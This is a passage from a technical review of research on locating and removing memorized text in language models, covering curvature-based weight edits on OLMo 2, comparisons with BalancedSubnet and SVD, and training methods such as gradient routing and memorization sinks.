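The ranking also doesn't account for how much of each component the matrix contains. Curvature predicts the effect of a small change, but the edit deletes the whole component, which is a large change if Cᵢⱼ is large. A better estimate of the damage would be ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², although this assumes that the curvature stays constant as the component is removed. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit on OLMo 2 1B, includes a planned comparison of the original ranking with one based on λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Its page lists the original paper's figures as the expected results but gives none of its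 own.

### Recall and perplexity

The researchers tested recall on two kinds of text. The first was 1,000 passages from Dolma, a collection of training text for the OLMo models, with 64-token prefixes and 48-token continuations. They used half of these passages to tune the methods and half to test them. The second was 512 historical quotations, used only for testing, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens.

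They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses memorized passages to learn which individual weights to zero. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and doesn't use curvature. An output counts as near-exact if its edit distance from the true continuation is at most a quarter of the continuation's length.

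| Model and edit | Exact, training text | Exact, quotations | Near-exact, quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |
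| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |

The quotation result supports the dedicated-components view, using a test that many earlier removal experiments left out. The K-FAC edit stopped the 7B model from reciting most of the quotations, even though the researchers had not used them to choose the directions or the settings. Recall of different texts must therefore depend on something shared in the edited layers.

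BalancedSubnet left memorization at 6.0% on the training text and 60.0% on quotations. Much of that gap could come from the length of the continuations rather than a failure to generalize. If a model made independent errors on 6% of tokens, it would complete 5% of 48-token continuations and 61% of eight-token ones. BalancedSubnet seems to have disrupted the training text more than a 6% error rate would, since its outputs there differed from the originals by about 86% in edit distance. Comparing the methods on the same quotations avoids the length problem, and there the K-FAC edit was clearly more effective.

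The researchers also describe the Dolma test inconsistently. The paper says the test passages were separate from those used to train BalancedSubnet, but Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where the researchers work, says the methods had been trained on them. If the paper is right, BalancedSubnet also generalizes well to new passages of a similar kind.

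SVD did almost as well as K-FAC in the 7B model, which weakens the evidence that curvature identifies the memorized text. The researchers suggest the two methods may pick out similar directions, but they did not test this. In the 1B model, K-FAC did better than SVD on quotations by 12 percentage points. The comparison does not include removing random directions, which would show how much recall survives general damage of the same size. Still, general damage alone is unlikely to explain the lost recall, because perplexity rose much less than when Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed attention heads at random.

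The edit still made the 7B model substantially worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose by 20%, which left it barely better than the unedited 1B model. The edit also changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did. On a scale where 1 means the ten highest-ranked tokens and their order are unchanged, the K-FAC model scored 0.91 and the BalancedSubnet model 0.97.

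Samples from the edited models show a difference that perplexity doesn't measure. Given a memorized prefix, the BalancedSubnet model often repeated the word "measure", while the K-FAC model usually wrote a plausible alternative. Given the opening of Emily Dickinson's poem "Heaven—is what I cannot reach", the K-FAC model wrote new lines about the Earth in a similar style. But it still recited the start of the US Constitution's preamble and a verse from the Gospel of Matthew. Both occur in many documents, so the weights that the model uses to recite them may have had enough average curvature to survive the edit.

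### Altered prompts

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether moving the start or end of the prefix would recover more text, following the stress tests by Huang and colleagues. Shifting the prefixes raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the K-FAC edit, from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet, and from 6.3 to 12.8 after SVD.

The researchers concluded that these methods resist altered prompts better than the two fine-tuning methods tested earlier, where altered prompts recovered 13 to 16 more tokens. The amount of recovered text is smaller here, but altered prompts still doubled it. The two studies also used different models and passages.

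The reported stress tests don't include reworded prefixes. The main recall tests used only greedy decoding, which missed many recoverable continuations in tests by Hakimi and colleagues. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect some of it could return after further training.

### Effects on reasoning, facts and arithmetic

The researchers next tested the edited 7B model on other tasks and measured how much of its original score it kept. Open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer, while closed-book questions require the model to recall it.

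| Task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9% to 16.1% |

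In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260, but the edited one got 220. Their explanations were otherwise identical, though the researchers note that the two models' answers are not always this similar.

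Some losses were larger than the ranges in the table, which cover only selected benchmarks. On multistep arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model kept only 40% of its original performance. On object counting, it fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Gains in logical reasoning were small by comparison. On Boolean expressions, the model gave 12 more correct answers out of 250.

Accuracy on facts barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell 78% from its original level for relations between companies and their chief executives. The researchers ranked the relations by frequency using an indirect measure from an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking is approximate. Still, averaging would produce this pattern, because fewer passages depend on the weights for a rare fact.

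### Two readings of the overlap

The results on logical reasoning favour the dedicated-components view. The same edit affects recitation and reasoning very differently, which is hard to explain if both use the same directions in these layers. The removed directions also seem useful for many memorized passages, including ones the researchers did not use in tuning.

However, those directions do much more than help the model recite. Even before the edit, both memorized and other text activated them, differing only in how strongly. In layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Deleting such flat directions also damaged factual recall and arithmetic, as the shared-machinery view would predict.

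The two readings are compatible if the model has weight directions for rarely used content, such as a quotation, an obscure fact or a particular sum. These directions would be separate from those used for reasoning, but not specific to verbatim recall. Merullo and colleagues describe memorization as probably highly distributed.

BalancedSubnet shows that a model can lose much of its recall without losing as much factual knowledge or arithmetic. After that edit, the 7B model kept 98% of its score on TriviaQA, 97% on PopQA and 90% on GSM8K. (Its reported score on factual relations is 0.268, compared with 74.855 for the original model, which suggests either a near-total collapse or a different scale.) But BalancedSubnet did more damage to some language tasks, such as sorting words and judging the order of adjectives, and it left the recall of most quotations intact. So it doesn't show that an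 edit can reduce recall as broadly as K-FAC does without damaging factual knowledge.

The damage to arithmetic is weaker evidence that it shares machinery with recall, because arithmetic is easily disrupted. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested models on 200 simple arithmetic problems, checking only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of the network sharply reduced accuracy, although this edit did not target memorized text. The directions that the K-FAC edit removes might contain a precise method for calculation or memorized answers, and the researchers consider both explanations possible.

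Differences in scoring could also exaggerate the contrast with reasoning. Exact recall and arithmetic require precise outputs, while many of the reasoning tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model can get many right by guessing. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in maths but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

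To connect the losses to particular directions, the researchers compared how strongly each task activated the flat and sharp ends of the spectrum. Memorized text activated the flat end about 1.6 times as strongly as questions that came with a source text. Arithmetic also activated it more than ordinary text did. These differences broadly predicted which abilities the edit would damage. But two tasks can both activate the flattest half of the directions without activating the same directions within it. A more direct test would remove only the directions that respond most to memorized text and check whether the model can still do arithmetic.

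### Choosing the late layers

Merullo and colleagues needed examples of memorized text to choose where to apply the edit, though not to make the edit itself. They tried combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%, and used known memorized passages to see which settings worked. Goodfire says future versions might be able to choose the settings without such examples, and describes the current edit as potentially "heavy-handed".

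The edited layers are about three-quarters of the way through the network, whereas Stoehr and colleagues' gradients, Huang and colleagues' swaps and Eichin and colleagues' training analysis all pointed to early layers. Those studies used other models and also measured something different. The search in OLMo 2 favored layers where an edit stopped recall without much harm to other predictions. An edit to a late layer disturbs fewer subsequent layers, as in Menta and colleagues' experiments on attention. The chosen layers may therefore be the best place to interrupt recall, even if earlier layers store the text.

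The edit changes how neurons respond to the residual stream, so it could prevent late layers from using a signal that early layers have already written. Copying the original matrices from layers 23 to 25 back into the edited model would restore recall whether those layers store the passages or only use that signal, so this test could not distinguish the two explanations. Copying them into a model that was not trained on the passages would be more informative.

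### Tests in image classifiers and small transformers

The edit works more cleanly on image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10% of its training images, and it gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of them. After they edited its first and last MLPs, it gave the wrong label for only 3.5% and the correct label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed as many wrong labels but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. As in Maini and colleagues' experiments, the wrong labels contradicted the model's general knowledge, whereas memorized passages usually don't.

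In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea without the K-FAC approximation. They computed the exact Fisher information for each layer of a small image classifier, whose training data included 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cut-off separated the two.

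The researchers also found signs that the memorized noise images share directions. They removed the nine directions that mattered most for a single noise image, and repeated this for different images. On average, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. Similarly, the K-FAC edit affected quotations that the researchers had not used to design it. For photographs with wrong labels, however, removing the directions for one image left recall of the others almost unchanged.

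The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. When 10% of the training photographs had wrong labels, the sharpest directions across the whole network favoured correct labels only when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labelled images. When the sample included the wrong labels, the separation largely disappeared, though it remained in some layers.

Bernstein and colleagues trained small three-block transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt, using a fixed set of rules. The models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as they memorized the training set. Removing low-curvature directions from the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost ability on new rules but made the models worse at the memorized ones. Removing them from any other component made the models worse at both. This agrees with the evidence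 from Pythia that MLPs store much of the memorized content, although these models had memorized rules instead of strings.

Other researchers have used low-curvature directions to change a model while protecting its existing abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to find these directions and restricts edits to them. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies the same principle to learning and unlearning, including training on maths and code. If a model can learn new skills through changes in these directions, low curvature can't be a reliable sign of verbatim memorization. These methods make limited changes to the weights, whereas the OLMo 2 edit removes whole components.

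A linear model by Bernstein and colleagues shows why removing the flattest directions can take useful knowledge with it. The model has r useful features and d uninformative ones, each uninformative feature has a variance of 1, and the training set has n examples. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance is greater than

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 uninformative features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the estimated directions mix useful features with noise, so deleting the noise also deletes part of the useful features. A rare fact in a language model may be mixed with noise in a similar way.

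This suggests a further experiment on OLMo 2, in which more arithmetic is added to the text used to measure curvature. That should raise the average curvature of the directions needed for arithmetic, so the edit would keep more of them. If the edited model could then add correctly but still failed to recite, the two abilities would be separable, and the original overlap would have come largely from the choice of text. If recitation returned along with arithmetic, the case for shared directions would be much stronger.

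## Training models so that memorized text stays in separate neurons

The OLMo 2 experiments, like most earlier ones, were searches for memorized text in models trained in the ordinary way. If such a search can't separate recall from general ability, the reason may be how the model was trained rather than any necessary link between the two. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this in *Memorization Sinks* by training their own models. They concluded that ordinary training mixes the memory of natural text with general language ability, and that a modest change to training can keep much of that memory in neurons that developers can delete.

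### Natural stories and random strings

The researchers trained models with about 344 million parameters, similar to GPT-2 Medium, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models. Both training sets had 20,000 stories that appeared once. One set also had 100 other stories, each repeated 128 times. In the other set, the researchers attached a string of random tokens to each of 100 stories and repeated each combined text 128 times.

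They then looked for the responsible neurons with two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had compared, integrated gradients and Hard Concrete pruning. They zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in each layer and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on new stories. The aim was to raise the loss on the repeated text, and any rise on new stories counted as damage.

Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively with little damage to the model, but worked much less well on the natural stories. Pruning generally did more damage, and it also harmed the model more when removing natural stories. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, concluded that ordinary training isolates a sequence in specific neurons only if the sequence is highly atypical. This might explain why memorization looked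 easy to isolate in studies that used wrong labels. It also fits the finding that Pythia usually memorized shuffled text less well than normal text, since general skills can help a model store text only if the text has some structure.

Some of the contrast may come from measuring forgetting by the rise in loss. A model that has forgotten a random string drawn from GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens can only guess, which gives a loss of about 10.8 per token. But it can still predict much of a forgotten children's story from other stories, so forgetting the story raises the loss less. To raise the loss on a story as much as on a random string, an edit may have to damage the model's general ability. Comparing each edited model with one never trained on the repeated text would avoid this problem.

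The researchers also point out that losses on repeated and new stories fell together during training, whereas networks tend to memorize wrong labels in a distinct phase. As in Pythia, this timing is only weak evidence of shared weights. The failed removals are better evidence of entanglement, but they involved only two search methods, both of which select whole neurons. BalancedSubnet, which is designed to preserve the weights used for other text, might have worked better.

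### Why training might mix the two

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect entanglement. They analyze a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps, trained on many examples that appear once and one that repeats. Each input has general features, which other examples share, and the repeated example also has a private feature u that no other example activates. The network could therefore memorize the repeated example in a way that is easy to undo:

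W_sep = W* + Δuᵀ

Here W* is the smallest set of weights that fits all the other examples, and Δ is the change in output needed to get the repeated example right. Deleting the added term would not change the predictions on any other example.

Earlier work had proved that such a network, starting from suitable initial weights, converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. W_sep is not that solution, according to the theorem, so training does not converge to it. Suppose the repeated example activates one general feature and its private feature, each with strength 1, and the network must raise an output by 2. It could put a weight of 2 on the private feature alone, which gives a sum of squares of 4, but a weight of 1 on each feature has the same effect with a sum of only 2.

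However, the proof doesn't show that the network is free to spread the change in this way. If another example activates only that general feature, the network can't change the feature's weight without getting that example wrong, so the separated solution is the smallest. The theorem's assumptions don't exclude such cases. It needs the further assumption that the other examples leave the network some freedom in how it uses the general features of the repeated example.

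Even with that assumption, the theorem shows only that the separation is imperfect. A network that stored 1% of the change in general features would satisfy the theorem. The analysis also leaves out attention, uses squared error instead of the usual loss for language models, and covers a single memorized example. It makes entanglement plausible but doesn't support the researchers' broader claim that entanglement is "inherent to current training methods".

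### Restricting which neurons a passage can change

One way to keep memorized text in separate neurons is to control which neurons learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this. Every part of the network still helps compute the prediction, but the method sets some gradients to zero so that only chosen parts learn from a given text.

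Ghosal and colleagues adapted the method by reserving 5%, 10% or 30% of the neurons in each MLP for the repeated stories. Training on repeated stories updated only those neurons, and training on all other stories updated only the rest.

The resulting model was considerably worse than an ordinary one at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons switched on. A model also learns general language skills from repeated stories, but most of this model's neurons could not learn from them. Repeats made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training passages (39%), so those neurons lost a large share of their training data.

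Switching off the reserved neurons made the predictions worse still, and this damage grew as training went on. The reserved neurons had been active on every story, so the other neurons had adjusted to their output. For example, if the reserved neurons add 0.3 to the score of "Once" at the start of every story, the other neurons learn to add 0.3 less. Deleting the reserved neurons then leaves the score 0.3 too low on all stories, including those that never updated the deleted neurons.

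The researchers call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear network. They compare the network after deletion with one that never saw the memorized example. If both have since made N updates on other examples with learning rate γ, their outputs on an input x differ by at least

N γ (1 − γ)ᴺ c² ‖x‖

where c is the smallest similarity between any two inputs, which the proof assumes is above zero. In the main text, the researchers simplify this to a bound that grows in proportion to N, and say it predicts that co-adaptation increases with training. But the full bound grows only until N is about 1/γ. With a learning rate of 0.01, it peaks at about 100 updates and is close to zero by 1,000. The evidence for continuing growth is therefore the experiment, not the theorem.

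Other researchers have found ways around both problems, at least for removing whole topics. Cloud and colleagues repaired the damage from deletion with a few steps of fine-tuning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage during training by switching off the reserved parameters for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which set the model back by the equivalent of about 5% of its training compute. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same number as for a model trained without biology and related subjects, compared with 50 steps after a conventional unlearning method.

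Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also let specialized text update the shared parameters some of the time. They added a small removable module to each MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their 800-million-parameter model, text on a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared parameters half the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module was active 20% of the time, which trained the shared parameters to work with or without it. In models of up to five billion parameters, removing modules gave results close to those from leaving their subjects out of the training data.

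These studies show that gradient masking failed in the TinyStories experiment partly because of how the researchers applied it. But a memorized story may be harder to confine to separate neurons than a subject such as virology, which has its own vocabulary and facts, because the story may differ from other stories only in its exact wording.

### How memorization sinks work

Ghosal and colleagues' own method lets every passage update a set of shared neurons and also gives it some extra ones, called memorization sinks. It builds on the technique that Maini and colleagues had used to delete wrong labels from image classifiers. In the TinyStories model, which has 4,096 neurons in each MLP, it works as follows:

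1. Give each passage an identifier that stays the same whenever the passage appears.
2. Keep 70% of the neurons in each MLP, about 2,870, active for all text. The remaining 1,230 or so form a pool of sinks.
3. Use the identifier to select 30% of the pool, about 370 neurons, and switch off the rest of the pool while training on that passage. The selection is effectively random, but it is the same for every copy.
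4. Train as usual, with the passage updating all the active neurons.
5. After training, switch off the whole pool.

There are far fewer sinks than passages, so any two passages have about 110 sinks in common. The table compares which MLP neurons each method uses:

| Training method | Active on a repeated passage | Updated by a repeated passage | Updated by other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | All | All |
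| Gradient masking | All | Reserved neurons | All except reserved neurons |
| Memorization sinks | Shared neurons and the passage's sinks | Shared neurons and the passage's sinks | Shared neurons and that text's sinks |

The shared neurons, those outside the pool, can't come to depend on a fixed set of sinks, because the active set changes from passage to passage. They can still memorize, but the researchers expected them to memorize less because training on other text interferes with what they learn. They are active for all other text, while each sink is active for only 30% of it, so the sinks retain more of a passage between its appearances. Once the sinks help the model predict the passage well, the passage produces small gradients and the shared neurons have little to learn from it.

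A simplified analysis makes the first part of this argument precise. It considers the score of the token that follows a memorized prefix, and sets an upper limit on the contribution of the shared neurons and a lower limit on that of the sinks:

shared ≤ γ[k(1 − c_min) − (N − k) ε c_min]  
sinks ≥ γ[k(1 − c_max) − (N − k) p ε c_max]

The passage appears k times in N updates, and γ is the learning rate. The similarity between the passage's activations and those of other text is ε, and c_min and c_max bound the probability the network can give a token. In each line, the first term is what the passage's own appearances add, and the second is what other text erases. The second term is smaller for the sinks because it is multiplied by p, the share of other text for which a sink is active.

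The analysis assumes that the memorized token is never the correct next token in other text. In real prose it often is, and training on that text then strengthens the prediction in the shared neurons. This suits the method's purpose, because a model should still be able to predict such words after the memorized passage is removed.

The researchers also observed the effect of interference directly by repeating one story every 40 updates during training. Under ordinary training, the loss on the story kept rising between appearances and falling after each one. With sinks, these swings were smaller late in training and the loss stayed lower.

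### Results with the sinks switched off

On TinyStories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. Both did better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had learned something general from the repeats.

An ordinary model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With its sinks removed, the new model's loss was about 66% of that of a model that had never memorized them. If the loss without memorization were 1.5 per token, for instance, the new model's would be about 1.0, so it would typically give each correct token a probability of 37% instead of 22%. The shared neurons had therefore kept some memory of the stories, though probably not enough to recite long stretches. The researchers reported losses, not how much text the model could reproduce, so the results are hard to compare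 with extraction rates.

They also trained larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on one and two billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general training dataset, and a small part was 5,000 repeated TinyStories examples. Under ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Training with sinks and then removing them closed at least half of this gap. For example, if the losses were 0.01 on repeated stories and 2 on new ones, closing half the gap would raise the first to about 1. The loss on new stories stayed close to its level under ordinary training, and was at least as low as when the model saw each story only once.

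So a model can keep much of its memory of natural text in neurons that it doesn't need for other text. This counts against a strong form of the shared-machinery view, in which such memory can't be separated from general ability at all. But it doesn't show that Pythia or OLMo have such neurons, because nothing in their training encouraged this separation. The ordinary models in the same study are a closer comparison, and natural stories were hard to remove from them.

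The larger runs are also a limited guide to real models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on little more than one token per parameter, while a common guideline is about 20. Model size itself seems to be less of an obstacle, since larger models lost less general ability than smaller ones in the TinyStories experiments.

The method depends on consistent identifiers. When the researchers gave repeated stories a wrong identifier 10% of the time, the sinks still isolated most of the memorization, but at 50% they were much less effective. The method also broke down when 70% of the pool was active for each passage, probably because the sinks were then exposed to too much interference.

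In the larger runs, each document's identifier was a hash, a number computed from its exact tokens. A copy with one changed comma would get a different hash and therefore different sinks. This could be a serious weakness on real data, because Liu and colleagues found that models can also learn a passage from near-copies.

### Separate sinks for each source

According to the *Memorization Sinks* project page, the researchers mainly tested removing all the sinks together, which would erase every memorized passage, wanted or not. The paper also left adversarial extraction for later work. The same researchers addressed both points in a follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026).

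The new method assigns sinks to sources, such as articles or groups of related documents, and keeps them after training. When a task requires information from a source, the software switches on that source's sinks. To remove the source's influence, it switches on the sinks of the most similar other source instead.

The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for any one article. To test whether the model knew a fact from an article, they adjusted the answers' probabilities for length, then divided the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. They counted the fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

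Without an article's sinks, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept facts that appeared in several. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two fine-tuning methods for unlearning, applied to the finished model, damaged shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were meant to remove.

For a test closer to verbatim memorization, the researchers trained another model on web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books, with one set of sinks for all the books. They then searched for adversarial prompts that would make it reproduce the books' text. Without the books' sinks, the model was about as resistant to these prompts as a model that had never trained on the books. When fine-tuned on part of the text, it also relearned the books about as quickly as the other model learned them. The same fine-tuning reversed a conventional unlearning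 method within ten steps.

It is unclear how much of the books this model could recite in the first place. In a printed sample, the researchers switched on the books' sinks and gave the model the opening sentence up to "were proud". Its output mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley but didn't reproduce the real continuation.

Switching off a source's sinks also leaves what they learned in the model's weights, so anyone with the model and the source's identifier could switch them back on. The researchers suggest zeroing the sinks for permanent removal, but in their experiments they only switched them off. In the Wikipedia model, each sink is active for about one article in 80, or 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's sinks would therefore remove about one of the 100 sinks that each remaining article uses in each layer. Deleting the sinks of 100 articles would remove about 72% of all sinks.

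Developers must also define the sources before training, and the researchers have no solution yet for requests that don't match a defined source. This is a particular problem for verbatim memorization, because models mostly memorize text that occurs many times. In the 2025 experiments, every copy of a story normally had the same identifier and therefore activated the same sinks. If a famous speech appears in hundreds of articles, each copy activates different sinks, and the shared neurons would probably learn the speech as they learn facts that appear in several articles.
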